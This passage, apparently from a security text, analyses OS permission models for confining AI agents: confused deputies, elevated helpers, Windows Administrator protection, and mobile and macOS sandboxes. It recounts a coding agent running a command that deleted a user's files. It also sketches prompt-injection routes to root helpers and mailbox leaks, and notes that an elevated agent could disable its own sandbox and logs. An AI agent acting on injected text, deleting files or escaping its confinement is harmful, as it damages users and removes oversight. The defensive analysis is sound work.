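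The compiler also collected statistics about which language features people used. It kept them in a folder called SYSX, which customers could not write to. The operators therefore gave the compiler a special right to write to it. SYSX also held the company's billing file.

One customer learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the output file for debugging information. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had the right to write in SYSX, and the debugging output replaced the billing records. The customer had no right to access that file, but every permission check had worked as designed.

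The obvious repairs fail. Making the compiler refuse output names in other folders would block customers who had good reasons to send output there. Refusing only names in SYSX could still block people with legitimate access to files in that folder. Refusing the billing file by name would leave the folder's other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to add each new sensitive file to the list of refused names. Hardy points out that the output code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the operators later gave the compiler an extra right.

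In Hardy's analysis, the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and its own special right, and could not specify which one to use. Tymshare added a system call for switching between them. This prevented the original mistake, but some programs needed more than two authorities, and files were not the only things that needed protection. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and authorize its use. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would hold another for the statistics file. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not pass one to the compiler.

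Suppose a printer manufacturer installs a helper that runs as root and replaces the printer's software with whatever update file a program names. The helper accepts requests from any process in Alice's account, including her agent, which might send one because a web page contained an instruction to do so. The kernel lets the helper open and install the file because it checks the helper's identity, which is root. This removes the boundary between Alice's account and root, although neither she nor the agent had an administrator's password.

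If the printer app's elevated helper checked that each request came from the app, the agent would be unable to contact the helper directly. But an agent running in the same account may still be able to operate the app or change the settings it loads, so the helper also needs rules limiting what it will do for the app.

One option is to let the helper install only files signed by the manufacturer, and only in a fixed place. If the helper also refuses old versions with known flaws, an agent could do no more than install a genuine update. For files that belong to the user, the helper can temporarily take on the requester's identity, which Windows calls impersonation. This resembles Tymshare's switch and has a similar weakness, because a programmer has to remember to do it everywhere the helper opens a file. An alternative close to Hardy's solution is for the app to open the file itself and pass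 the open connection to the helper, as the shell did for `cat`.

Hardy warned that systems that added capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes had the disadvantages of both. Hardy's company built its operating system, KeyKOS, on capabilities from the start. Helpers on today's desktops mix the two approaches in the way Hardy warned about, so their safety depends heavily on how careful each developer is.

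### Separating the privileged part of a program

Developers can also reduce the amount of code that holds the dangerous rights. *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) calls this privilege separation and demonstrates it on OpenSSH, software for logging in to a computer over a network. OpenSSH's server needs root's rights to start sessions under other people's accounts, and it also has to interpret data from strangers who haven't logged in yet. When a single process did both jobs, a programming error in the code that interpreted this data could give an attacker root's rights.

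In the separated version, a small process called the monitor keeps root's rights, while another process handles the network. According to OpenSSH's documentation, the network process runs under a special account before login and is confined to an empty folder. When it needs a privileged step, such as checking a password, it sends the monitor a request. An attacker who takes over the network process gains only that account's few rights and the ability to send requests to the monitor.

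Provos and colleagues report that the design prevented known vulnerabilities in earlier versions of OpenSSH, including some discovered only after they had implemented it. This is better evidence than a list of patched bugs, because it shows that the design can protect against mistakes its designers had not foreseen. OpenSSH has since made privilege separation mandatory.

For an agent, the same design means keeping the model's harness, its tools and any graphical interface out of the privileged process. The remaining helper still uses its privileges on behalf of its callers, so splitting the program achieves very little if the helper accepts requests to run arbitrary commands as root.

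### Drivers beneath the sandbox

Third-party drivers extend the problem to the kernel. A fan-control app, for example, may install a driver to read temperatures and set fan speeds. The driver accepts requests from ordinary programs but runs with full kernel privileges. If it checks those requests badly, it becomes a confused deputy with more rights than root normally uses.

A flawed driver endangers the boundary that Microsoft defines as keeping processes without administrator rights from accessing or changing kernel code and data. Every process sandbox on the machine depends on this boundary. A sandbox can reduce the danger by blocking the agent's access to the driver, but it cannot repair the driver, and any flaw the agent can still reach is in a layer the sandbox depends on.

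The best remedy is to move the driver's code out of the kernel and into an ordinary process with access to one device. macOS and Windows both support this for some kinds of hardware. If the code must stay in the kernel, Windows can use memory integrity, which relies on the hypervisor to check what code may run there. Microsoft planned to extend it to more eligible computers from October 2026, according to an announcement reposted as *Microsoft expanding memory integrity protection across Windows 11 devices*. Memory integrity makes it harder to run new code in the kernel, but a permitted driver with a flaw can still do damage through its existing code. Running the agent in a virtual machine avoids most of this exposure because the virtual machine's kernel doesn't contain the host's drivers.

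### Why an administrator's two tokens were not enough

The design of User Account Control weakens isolation on Windows in another way. Ben's limited and full access tokens belong to the same account, so programs running with either one use the same profile, which includes his documents, his program settings and his part of the registry. *Evolving the Windows User Model* (spoofy, 2025), on Microsoft's security blog, calls the shared profile a major design compromise.

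An elevated program can weaken an agent's isolation if it relies on something that an unelevated program can change. Some Windows components looked in the user's part of the registry to find out which program to start next. An unelevated process could change that entry and make Windows start the wrong program with full rights. Auto-elevation made this worse. Since Windows 7, certain trusted components had been able to elevate without a prompt, so this could happen without the user noticing.

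Microsoft's response in Windows 11 is Administrator protection. The user works with limited rights, and when a program needs administrator rights, the user must approve it, normally through Windows Hello with a face, fingerprint or PIN. According to Microsoft's *Administrator protection* (2026), Windows then uses a hidden administrator account to create a token for the program, and destroys the token when the process ends.

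The hidden account is linked to Ben's but has its own folders and part of the registry, so a setting that Ben's agent plants in his profile no longer controls what an elevated program reads by default. The account has no password, and spoofy explains that only certain system processes may sign in to it. Microsoft also removed nearly all silent elevation, including for about 92 programming interfaces and 23 apps. A few startup entries still elevate automatically, but only an administrator can change them.

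Microsoft tested the new design against 79 known ways around User Account Control, and it fully or partly blocked all but one. The test used old techniques, so it is weaker evidence about new ones. *Windows Administrator Protection* (2026), by Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, reports nine ways to bypass the design. Microsoft fixed them all, some before the first official release and the rest in later security updates.

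Administrator protection still relies on Ben's judgment. He may approve a familiar program without knowing that it will load a library someone has altered. A terminal he elevates also stays elevated until he closes it. The feature doesn't fix the flaws in a badly designed helper or driver either.

### What broke, and where the feature stands

Programs designed for one profile now use Ben's when they run normally and the hidden account's when they run elevated. If Ben saves a document from an elevated program, it goes by default into the hidden account's Documents folder, where he may not think to look. If he chooses a dark theme in Notepad, the elevated Notepad stays light.

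Visual Studio extensions, for example, are usually installed for one user, so they are missing when the program runs elevated under the hidden account. Some settings also differ between the two modes, and a new project may end up in a folder that Ben cannot open without elevation. Microsoft described most of the incompatibilities as minor but said that a few could block some kinds of work, and it did not support running Visual Studio elevated with the feature on. In September 2026, users commenting on Brink's tutorial *Enable or Disable Administrator Protection for Admin Approval Mode in Windows 11* reported that software from AMD, Logitech and Intel requested elevation, and that the AMD and Logitech prompts appeared at every sign-in. These are individual reports and don't show how common the problem is.

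Compatibility problems also delayed the release. Microsoft included Administrator protection in an optional update in October 2025 but had disabled it by 1 December because of what Google Project Zero describes as an application compatibility issue. In a January 2026 note, Microsoft called it a reliability issue and promised to bring the feature back. The feature returned to a test version of Windows that March, switched off by default, according to Microsoft's *Announcing Windows 11 Insider Preview Build 26300.7965 (Dev Channel)* (2026).

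A wider release began on 27 August 2026. Microsoft's *August 27, 2026—KB5120998 (OS Builds 26200.9278 and 26100.9278) Preview* (2026) describes a gradual rollout, and *What is new in Windows 11 for August 2026* (2026) reports that it would continue with the September security update. The feature is available on the Home, Pro, Enterprise and Education editions, but not yet on Microsoft's cloud PCs. It is still off by default, although Microsoft said in 2025 that it aimed to change this "very soon".

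Microsoft has also changed its position on whether Administrator protection is a security boundary. Holdsworth (2024), in *Administrator protection on Windows 11*, announced it as a new security boundary and promised to fix any reported security bugs. User Account Control, by contrast, was only defence in depth, an extra obstacle that Microsoft doesn't guarantee. In May 2025 Microsoft again told developers that elevation was now a security boundary. According to the August 2026 release note, however, Administrator protection "is not classified as a formal security boundary".

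The servicing criteria match the later wording. In the May 2026 revision, Microsoft does not list Administrator protection as a boundary, and it states that only listed components are boundaries. The classification matters because Microsoft intends to patch serious flaws in boundaries, but by default defers User Account Control bypasses to a future version of Windows.

In practice, Microsoft has done more for Administrator protection than its current wording promises. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42829* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, records a bypass published in June 2026 with a high severity score of 7.8 out of 10. Windows builds from 26100.8655 onwards are not affected. Arguably, the older guarantees should also cover some bypasses, since Microsoft lists the separation between user accounts as a boundary and the hidden administrator is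 a separate account. But a company deciding how to confine its agents should go by the current wording. Administrator protection makes it harder for an agent to gain elevated rights, but Microsoft does not promise that it will always prevent this.

### Why elevation matters when the files are already exposed

An agent can do much of its potential harm without any of these routes. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* retells a bug report that the developer Mike Wolak filed in October 2025. Claude Code had run a command that tried to delete everything on a Linux system, starting at the root folder. The log showed thousands of refusals for system folders, whose files Wolak could have downloaded again, but all of the user's own files were gone. Docker sells sandboxes for agents and has a reason to choose frightening cases, but this outcome follows directly from how Linux checks permissions.

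Elevation adds to the damage by making code harder to remove. Without elevation, code in Alice's account can restart itself through her settings files, but an administrator can remove it by deleting the account. Code that has become a service or a driver survives the deletion, and the owner may have to reinstall the operating system to be sure it has gone.

An elevated agent can also read and change Ben's files, so the separate accounts no longer protect the rest of the family. In a company the damage may spread further. Microsoft warns that malicious code running with elevated rights can capture login tokens and use them to reach other computers on the network.

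The strongest reason to block elevation is that an elevated agent may be able to remove its own confinement. Microsoft notes that administrators can disable security features and uninstall security updates. An administrator can normally also change a sandbox's rules, the firewall that limits where an agent may send data, and the log of the agent's commands. For the same reason, some sandboxes need an administrator to set them up. If Alice's agent runs in a sandbox that hides her photographs, gaining elevated rights could give it access to them as well as to the system files. A virtual machine makes this harder, because root inside it does not have administrator rights on the host.

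## Per-application isolation on phones

Phones use per-application isolation, in which the operating system treats each application as a separate principal, confines it separately, and by default denies it access to other applications' data. Alice still has to unlock her phone and approve some requests, but an app doesn't inherit her rights, so it cannot read her browser profile or documents just because she started it.

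*The Android Platform Security Model* (Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues, 2019) lists five rules behind Google's Android, one of which is to treat each app as a security principal separate from the user. The paper contrasts this with desktop systems, where ransomware can encrypt all of a user's files without breaking any rule of the security model. On Android, a malicious app would first have to escape its sandbox to encrypt other apps' private data.

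Another rule requires the user, the app's developer and the platform all to consent to an action. Suppose Alice sends a picture from a gallery app to a chat app. She chooses the chat app from a menu, the gallery's developer has written code to offer the picture, and the chat app's developer has written code to accept it. Android passes on only that picture. Because the developers have a veto, a malicious app cannot trick Alice into handing over the chat app's private files, but she also cannot open those files herself unless the developer has provided a way.

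### How Android separates applications

Android reuses the Unix permission check but uses user IDs to identify apps as well as people. When Alice installs an app, Android gives it its own user ID, between 10,000 and 19,999. If several people share a device, Android adds 100,000 times the person's number to the app's ID, so app 10,007 runs as 1,010,007 for person number 10. Alice's and Ben's copies of the same app are therefore different principals.

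Each app's user ID also owns a private folder that other apps cannot open by default. If a card game tries to open the password manager's database, the kernel compares the two apps' user IDs and denies access, just as it would deny Alice access to Ben's private files on a laptop.

User IDs alone did not fully isolate apps. The owner of a Unix file can change its mode bits, so a careless developer could make an app's data readable by every other app. Processes running as root passed nearly every permission check. Android therefore added SELinux, a part of the Linux kernel that enforces a system-wide policy apps cannot change. A request must satisfy both this policy and the file permissions. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox*, all third-party apps at first shared one set of SELinux rules, so only their user IDs separated them. Apps built for Android 9 or later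 each have their own SELinux sandbox and cannot make their data accessible to every other app.

Neither check helps much if an app can exploit a flaw in the kernel that performs them. Since Android 8, a filter has limited the system calls an app can make. Android had already restricted `ioctl`, a system call that sends special commands to drivers, because 59 percent of the kernel vulnerabilities within reach of apps involved it. Mayrhofer and colleagues attribute the vast majority of Android's kernel vulnerabilities to drivers from chip suppliers. Linux cannot sandbox a driver inside the kernel, so Android reduces the ways an app can reach one.

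An app that needs something outside its sandbox must list a declared permission in its manifest. Android has five classes of permission:

| Class | Example | How an app obtains it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Using the internet | Automatically at installation |
| Runtime | Location or camera | The user approves a prompt while using the app |
| Special access | Reading all notifications | The user turns it on in Settings |
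| Privileged | Changing secure system settings | The manufacturer grants it to a preinstalled app |
| Signature | Configuring the network interface | The app has the same signing key as the component that defines the permission |

Before Android 6, installing an app meant granting every permission it requested. Google moved requests for sensitive permissions to the moment of use because people could not judge them at installation. Android 10 let users restrict location access to times when the app is in use, and Android 11 added one-time permissions.

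Android still gives apps internet access automatically, which leaves a large gap in protection against data theft. Once Alice lets an app read her contacts, the app can send them to any server, because Android's sandbox does not by default include egress control, a limit on which outside computers a program may send data to.

Apps reach shared resources through brokers. A map app, for example, sends a message to Android's location service instead of opening the satellite receiver itself. Android attaches the sender's user ID to the message, and the service checks whether that ID has the location permission before replying.

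Apps can also act as brokers for their own data. An email app can give a PDF reader temporary access to one attachment, much as the shell gave `cat` an open file. This is safer than the older practice of making files readable by every app, which the Android Open Source Project blames for data leaks and confused deputies.

### How iOS separates applications

Apple reached a similar result without separate user IDs. According to Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS*, all third-party apps run under the same unprivileged Unix account, `mobile`. A sandbox restricts each app to its own home folder, whose location iOS chooses at random during installation. Apps can reach other information only through services that iOS provides, and the operating system's partition is read-only.

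Apple controls access to user data and to features such as iCloud with entitlements, which are permissions declared in the app's digital signature. An attacker who takes over a running app cannot add an entitlement, because doing so would invalidate the signature. Apple also uses entitlements for its own background services, which can then perform one privileged operation without running as root.

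To get a single photograph or document, an app can open a system picker. The picker runs outside the app and shows the user their whole collection, but the app receives only the items they select, so it doesn't need permission to read the rest.

iOS also controls which code can run at all. Apple's *App code signing process in iOS, iPadOS, tvOS, visionOS, and watchOS* explains that the kernel requires a signature based on an Apple-issued certificate for all executable code. An app can load libraries that come with the system or that carry the same developer team's identifier. This removes most of the plug-in problem that Quinn described for brokers on the Mac.

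A program could get around code signing by writing new instructions into memory and then running them. iOS normally prevents this by not allowing memory to be both writable and executable. Apple's Safari browser has a special entitlement to use such memory because it translates JavaScript into machine code while running it.

### Why phones could adopt it

According to Google's *Android Security Paper* (2026), people on desktops could try a web-based email service with little worry, whereas installing an email program meant trusting its developer with their whole user account. Android's designers had seen this problem and wanted installed apps to be more like web pages in this respect, without giving up the speed of native code.

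Android's designers had no existing Android programs to keep working, so the first developers wrote their apps for the sandbox from the start. Microsoft, by contrast, had to redirect the files that old Windows programs wrote to protected folders. Phone users also had no habit of editing one program's files with another. Desktop users expect to write a letter in one program, compress it with a second and attach it to an email in a third, all by opening the same folder.

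A single main source of apps also helped, though in different ways on the two systems. According to Apple's *Intro to app security for iOS and iPadOS*, iPhone users outside the European Union must get their apps from the App Store, where Apple reviews each one. Companies can also distribute their own apps to employees. Android lets people install apps from anywhere, and its certificates show only that an update comes from the same developer as the original app, not who that developer is. Its sandbox therefore has to contain even apps that nobody has vetted.

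Google's control of its store also helps it tighten the sandbox later. By the time Android 10 restricted access to shared storage, there were millions of apps, and many relied on that access. Android 10 let developers postpone the change, but Android 11 removed this exemption for apps that target Android 11. Google Play requires new apps and updates to target a recent version of Android, so developers who want to stay in the store cannot keep the old rules indefinitely. Microsoft had no comparable control over the developers of Windows programs.

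Google also requires manufacturers to follow this design. Its compatibility rules for Android 9, for example, required a separate user ID and process for each app, according to the Android Open Source Project's *9.2. UID and Process Isolation*. They also allowed several apps to share an ID if the apps were properly signed.

### What it rules out

Alice's coding agent would be much less useful as an ordinary phone app. On her laptop, it opens files she made in an editor, downloads a compiler and runs the compiled program. On an iPhone, the editor's files are in another container, and the kernel blocks the compiled program because it has no valid signature. Developers can offer tools that interpret code inside their own app, but not a terminal that runs any program Alice downloads.

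Android is less strict: it accepts native code in any language and lets apps load code after installation. Mayrhofer and colleagues note that malware often does this to hide from the store's scanners, and suggest a special permission as a possible remedy. But since Android 10, an app built for current versions can't directly start a program file from its own writable folder, which rules out the usual way of installing command-line tools. An app can include its own tools, but these cannot open other apps' private files. A coding agent on a phone can avoid the restrictions by running its commands on a remote computer, where the phone's sandbox offers no protection.

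Some useful programs need exceptions to the isolation between apps. A VPN app, which sends the phone's traffic through another network, can observe and block other apps' connections. Android allows this because the benefit is large and the user has clearly agreed, although the other apps' developers have not. Encryption limits what the VPN app can read.

### Accessibility services

The accessibility service, which Google created for people with disabilities, is the most important exception for agents. According to Android Authority, an app with this permission can read the screen's contents and perform gestures for the user. Screen readers need this access to read the text in every app aloud, and switch-control programs need it to press buttons for people who cannot touch them.

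The accessibility permission leaves the sandbox intact but makes it far less useful. Suppose a malicious app with this permission opens Alice's banking app and taps "Transfer". The malicious app can't read the banking app's private folder, but it doesn't need to, because the banking app reads those files under its own user ID and displays the balance. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, the malicious app has gained authority over the account without permission to read the bank's files. The banking app has become a confused deputy because it treats the tap as Alice's.

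Alice's consent to the accessibility service also overrides the veto of the other apps' developers. Android 16 partly restored that veto. According to heise online's *Android 17*, developers can hide sensitive content from accessibility services that aren't meant for people with disabilities. This works only in apps whose developers use the option.

Criminals often persuade victims to turn on the accessibility permission themselves. Android 16 therefore blocks a newly downloaded app from receiving it while the user is on a call with a number outside their contacts, according to Google's 2026 security paper. In March 2026, a test version of Android 17 restricted the permission further for people who had turned on Advanced Protection, an optional mode with stricter security. According to ThaiCERT's *Android 17 Enhances Security by Restricting Accessibility API Access* (2026), screen readers,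 voice control and braille tools keep their access in this mode, while password managers and automation apps lose it.

An agent that operates other apps is an automation app, so an outside developer who builds one on this permission risks losing access on phones with the strictest settings. The restriction makes sense for security because Android cannot tell from a series of taps whether an agent is ordering Alice's lunch or emptying her bank account.

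### Functions that apps publish for agents

In 2025 and 2026, Google developed two narrower ways for agents to use apps. One is AppFunctions. According to Google's *Overview of AppFunctions*, developers choose which functions agents may call, such as creating a task or searching emails, and describe each in ordinary language. Android indexes these functions. An agent finds a suitable one and supplies the inputs, and the app runs it and returns the result.

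In *The Intelligent OS*, McCullough (2026) gives the example of a user asking Google's assistant, Gemini, for pictures of a cat from Samsung's gallery app. Gemini calls the gallery's search function and displays the photographs it returns. It does not see the gallery's screen or get access to its folder. Gemini cannot delete a photograph this way unless the developer has published a function for doing so.

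An agent needs a specific permission to find or call the functions. Google's overview doesn't describe the system asking the user to approve each call, so any confirmation depends on the app or the agent. As of May 2026, Google was still testing the connection with Gemini privately, and only a limited number of apps and agents could use the whole system. iOS has a similar framework, App Intents, through which apps offer actions to Siri and the Shortcuts app.

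Even narrow functions let an agent carry information between apps that the sandbox keeps apart. One of Google's examples is a request to find a noodle recipe in Lisa's email and add the ingredients to a shopping list. The email app and the shopping app never exchange data directly, but the agent reads from one and writes to the other. If the email contained a prompt injection, the damage would depend on which other functions the agent could call. The injection could make the agent add an unwanted item to the shopping list, which is harmless, or leak the contents of the mailbox through a function that sends messages.

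### Screen automation on a virtual display

Most apps publish no functions for agents, so Google also built Computer Control, which lets an assistant use an app's ordinary screens. Only assistants that the phone's manufacturer has preinstalled can use it, according to Google's *Android Computer Control*. The assistant requests a session with up to six apps, which it uses one after another, and Android allows only one session at a time.

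The first time the assistant tries to use a particular app, Android itself shows a permission dialog. If Alice agrees, the app opens on a virtual display in the background. The assistant takes screenshots, decides what to do, and sends taps, swipes and text until the task is finished. Alice can watch and take over at any point.

The virtual display limits the assistant's view to the apps in the session, but within those apps it sees whatever Alice would see, including past orders and saved addresses. The dialog covers the app as a whole, not each step of the errand. The app's developer does not have to change anything. Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* describes the preinstalled assistant as in control.

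| Route | What the agent can see | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility service | Most of what any app displays | The user, once in Settings |
| AppFunctions | Descriptions of functions and the results of calls | The developer chooses the functions; Android restricts the callers |
| Computer Control | The screens of up to six apps in a session | The user approves the apps; the manufacturer chooses the assistant |

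Google also limits which apps Gemini can automate. Siddiqui (2026), in *Google’s hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*, found that Google's servers send phones a list of permitted apps, each with its signing certificate, so a fake app with the same name doesn't qualify. On 12 November 2026, the list contained 114 apps on the stable version of Android 17 and 20 more on a test version. Some listed apps, including Microsoft Word, did not yet work with the feature.

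The service started in March with six ride and food apps on Samsung's Galaxy S26, and later came to Google's Pixel 10. In November, Google announced the service's expansion to the UK, India and Japan. When Siddiqui asked Gemini to order a meal through the Indian delivery app Zomato, it found the restaurant, chose the dish and portion size, and added the meal to the basket, but left the payment to Siddiqui. Later that month, Singh (2026), in *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, tried groceries, food orders and rides and found the results imperfect but impressive.

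Stopping before payment is a weaker safeguard than limiting which apps the assistant can use. Android controls which apps belong to a session, but according to Google's documentation, the assistant is responsible for handing control back to the user for a transaction. Gemini is designed to do this, but if a misleading product page led it to classify a button as harmless, the virtual display would not prevent the tap. A bank or shop can add protection by requiring a fingerprint or password for each payment.

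Google's list also makes Google a gatekeeper. According to Google's 2026 security paper, Android's designers chose a strong sandbox so that a few powerful companies would not control which apps people could install. Alice can still install any agent she likes, but only a preinstalled assistant can use Computer Control, and Gemini can operate only the apps on Google's list. In India in November, for example, Gemini could operate Zomato but not its rival Swiggy.

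## Per-application isolation on Windows, macOS and desktop Linux

Desktop systems also have per-application isolation, but their developers added it only after programs had run with the user's full rights for decades. Windows, macOS and Linux all kept the permission check based on the user account and added a second check after it, which applies only to sandboxed programs. A program's developer or packager usually decides whether to sandbox it.

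Suppose Alice opens a photo from her Documents folder in a photo editor. If the editor is an ordinary program on Windows or Linux, it runs with her rights and can open the photo directly. It could also open her tax return without her noticing. A confined editor can't open the photo directly and has to get access to it another way.

Desktop sandboxes mostly restrict the app inside them and do little to protect that app's files from unsandboxed programs in the same user account, such as a coding agent started in a terminal. On a phone, every app runs in a sandbox, so each app's files are also protected from other apps.

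### AppContainer on Windows

Microsoft introduced the AppContainer sandbox with Windows 8 for a new kind of app. The access token of a process in an AppContainer holds the user's identity, an identifier for the app, and an identifier for each of the app's capabilities. "Capability" is Microsoft's term for a permission that an app declares, such as access to the internet, location or the microphone.

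Windows then checks permissions in two parts. The file's access control list must grant the requested access to Alice or one of her groups, and also to the app or one of its capabilities. The list for Alice's photo names her but not the editor, so the request fails the second part. The process also has a low integrity level, a label that by default stops it from changing objects with a higher level, even if their access control lists would allow it.

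To get the photo, the editor opens the Windows file picker, which runs outside the AppContainer. Alice selects the photo, and a broker gives the editor access to that one file. Normally, any program the editor starts gets the same restricted token.

Most desktop programs on Windows don't run in an AppContainer, even when they are packaged with MSIX, Microsoft's current package format for apps. According to Microsoft's *MSIX containerization overview*, a packaged app runs either in an AppContainer or with full trust, which gives it the same permissions as a standard desktop program. Windows redirects some of a full-trust app's changes to files and the registry, and keeps its installed files unchanged while it runs. But a full-trust editor can still open both Alice's photo and her tax return, just as an unpackaged editor could.

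Older programs converted to MSIX run with full trust by default, as do most programs built with WinUI 3, a Microsoft toolkit for desktop interfaces. Microsoft's *MSIX container* shows that a new WinUI 3 project requests full trust from the start, through the `runFullTrust` capability. Microsoft's *Windows apps* explains that the other capabilities matter mostly to apps in an AppContainer, so a packaged program may be able to do more than its list of capabilities suggests.

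Win32 app isolation is Microsoft's attempt to bring AppContainer to traditional desktop programs, which use the Win32 programming interface. Microsoft released a first preview in June 2023 (*Public Preview*, 2023). When the user selects a file, a component called the Brokering File System opens it for the isolated program. gHacks' *Improved Windows Security?* explains that selecting the file counts as permission, so Windows needs no separate prompt.

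Microsoft also offers a tool that helps developers find out which capabilities their program would need. The developer runs the program without isolation, and the tool logs each access that isolation would have blocked. This resembles the method that Chen and colleagues used in 2005 to find out why programs needed administrator rights.

Microsoft's *App isolation overview* says developers will have to change little or none of their code, but they still have to opt in to the feature and package their program for it. Sanfilippo (2023), in *Win32 App Isolation*, concludes that it protects against unintended breaches rather than rogue apps, since the developer of a rogue app would not use it. In December 2025, two and a half years after the first preview, Microsoft's documentation still labelled the feature a preview.

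### Microsoft's plans for 2026 and what has shipped

On 9 February 2026, Microsoft announced two initiatives that would also affect apps whose developers had never adopted a sandbox. Under the first, User Transparency and Consent, Windows would prompt the user when an app tries to access files, the camera or the microphone, or to install other software. Users could later review and withdraw their decisions. Microsoft's *Strengthening Windows trust and security through User Transparency and Consent* (2026) compares these prompts to those on smartphones and applies the same transparency expectations to AI agents as to apps.

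The second programme, Windows Baseline Security Mode, would by default let only properly signed apps, services and drivers run. Users and administrators could make exceptions for particular apps.

Microsoft gave no dates. It promised that existing "well-behaved apps" would keep working, and that it would start by showing users and administrators what their apps and agents do. It did not explain whether one approval would cover a single file or a whole folder, or whether Windows would treat a command-line agent as its own app or as part of the terminal. Both answers would matter a lot to Alice, because an approval she gave to her terminal could cover every agent she runs in it.

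So far, Microsoft has released part of the second programme for testing, under the name Windows baseline protection. Members of its Insider programme received a preview on 17 November 2026, and Microsoft plans a general release in 2027, according to its *A verifiable security state with Windows baseline protection* (2026). When the computer starts, Windows checks eight protections, including memory integrity, rules against unsigned or known vulnerable drivers, and secure boot, which blocks malicious software from loading at startup. The computer passes only if all eight are on, and switching one off requires a restart. Apps can query the result, and a remote service can require cryptographic proof of it.

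All eight protections already existed in Windows. They strengthen the kernel boundary that every process sandbox depends on, but they don't separate the programs in Alice's account from one another. The list also omits February's rule that ordinary apps must have a proper signature.

Microsoft described the November release as the first concrete result after a statement of principles, which suggests that the new consent prompts have not shipped. An ordinary photo editor on Windows can still read everything in the user's Documents folder without asking for permission.

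### The App Sandbox on macOS

Apple introduced the App Sandbox for outside developers in 2011. Since June 2012, it has required the sandbox for new apps in the Mac App Store, but developers who distribute their apps elsewhere can choose whether to use it. *State of the Sandbox* (Blochberger, Rieck and colleagues, 2019) describes how it works. Each sandboxed app has a container, which serves as its private home folder. To reach anything else, such as the network or the microphone, the app needs an entitlement. Apple documents about 50 entitlements for the sandbox, and its reviewers may ask the developer why an app needs a particular one.

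The Eclectic Light Company's *the app sandbox* (2023) explains that the most important entitlement for a photo editor is the one for files the user selects. The editor requests an Open dialog from macOS, and a system component called Powerbox displays it outside the editor's process. When Alice selects her photo, macOS adds that file to what the editor's sandbox permits. The editor still can't open her tax return in the same folder. If she selects the whole folder instead, the editor can open most of its contents. An app can also save a "security-scoped bookmark", which lets it open the same file again after a restart.

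A sandboxed macOS app can't start a child process with more rights than its own. For work that needs different rights, developers can add helpers that the operating system starts, each with its own sandbox settings. This allows the privilege separation that Provos and colleagues demonstrated on OpenSSH. In the Mac App Store, 94 of the 135 helpers that Blochberger and colleagues examined had fewer rights than the main app. Among apps from the download site MacUpdate, 199 of 283 helpers had more rights than the main app, and nearly all of those helpers ran without a sandbox. An attacker who took over such an app might be able to use its helper as a confused deputy.

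Blochberger and colleagues also found six apps in the Mac App Store that declared a sandbox but ran without one. On iOS, the kernel ensures that an app is sandboxed, but macOS sets up the sandbox from within the app's own process at launch. A bug made macOS misread these apps' entitlements and skip this step. The researchers saw no sign of malicious intent, and Apple fixed the bug in macOS 10.13.5.

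### Consent and notarization on macOS

macOS has a separate consent system, Transparency, Consent and Control (TCC), which also applies to programs without a sandbox. It covers the camera, the microphone, contacts and, since macOS 10.15, the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders.

Suppose Alice's editor is an ordinary Mac program. If she picks the photo in an Open dialog, macOS treats her choice as consent. If the editor tries to read her Documents folder on its own, the file permissions allow it, but macOS's TCC system asks her first. Once she agrees, the editor can also read the tax return in that folder. TCC is therefore less precise than the App Sandbox, but it restricts programs even if their developers didn't opt in.

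TCC also offers some of the protection that desktop sandboxes otherwise lack. *R+R* (Pastukhova, Synytsia and Stulova, 2024) reports that macOS now asks the user before one app opens another app's container. A coding agent without a sandbox would trigger the same question, unless Alice had given her terminal Full Disk Access. But TCC covers only selected data, and it does not normally protect the folder that holds Alice's private keys or a project folder elsewhere in her home folder.

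Apple's other checks identify software without confining it. A code signature shows which developer published a program and whether anyone has changed it since. For notarization, the developer sends the program to Apple, which scans it for known malware and issues a certificate if it finds none. A component called Gatekeeper checks the signature and the certificate before the program runs. According to Pastukhova and colleagues, since macOS 13 it has done so at every launch, not just the first.

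A notarized photo editor or agent can read everything that Alice's account and TCC allow. Prompt injection doesn't affect the result of Gatekeeper's check because it changes the agent's input without changing its code.

Apple requires notarized apps to use the hardened runtime, which by default blocks unsigned code and libraries from other developers. If an app has no entitlement for a resource such as the address book, the hardened runtime also suppresses the consent prompt, so the user can't grant access even by mistake. Blochberger and colleagues expected their results for apps outside the store to change drastically once Apple made notarization mandatory.

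### How many Mac apps use the sandbox

To measure sandbox adoption, Blochberger and colleagues downloaded all the free apps they could find in the German Mac App Store between November 2017 and September 2018, about a quarter of the store's apps. They added 4,672 apps from MacUpdate. They launched each app, waited about 30 seconds, and queried macOS to check whether the app was sandboxed. Pastukhova and colleagues, who work for the Mac software company MacPaw, repeated the study with apps collected around the start of 2024 and also included open-source apps.

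| Source of the apps | In a sandbox, 2019 study | In a sandbox, 2024 study |
|---|---|---|
| Mac App Store | 7,825 of 8,366 (93.5%) | 4,275 of 4,314 (99.1%) |
| MacUpdate | 511 of 4,672 (10.9%) | 147 of 564 (26.1%) |
| Open-source collections | Not studied | 313 of 1,757 (17.8%) |

Almost all the exceptions in the store in 2019 predated the requirement. Pastukhova and colleagues see the higher share on MacUpdate as a significant improvement, and suggest that Apple's rule for its own store has influenced developers elsewhere. They may be right, but the second MacUpdate sample was an eighth of the size of the first, and they did not check how many apps were in both. About three quarters of the MacUpdate apps still had no sandbox, years after Apple had made notarization mandatory.

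Apps distributed both inside and outside the Mac App Store give better evidence of the rule's effect. Blochberger and colleagues found 173 apps both in the store and on MacUpdate. Of these, 94 had a sandbox only in the store version, 53 had one in both versions, and 26 had none in either. The 2024 study found 50 apps both in the store and in the open-source collections, and 23 of them had a sandbox only in the store version. Developers of the apps sandboxed only in the store had a version that worked in the sandbox, but distributed another without it where Apple allowed this. Some of the versions outside the store may have been out of date or had features that the sandbox doesn't allow.

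Developers who had to use the sandbox seem to have used it reasonably. Blochberger and colleagues inspected the apps with the most entitlements and those with unusual combinations, and found nothing suspicious. Nearly 60 percent of weather apps could request the user's location, while games had the fewest rights. But updates added more than twice as many entitlements as they removed. About two thirds of sandboxed apps in both studies could open network connections, so an app that receives Alice's photo can often send it elsewhere.

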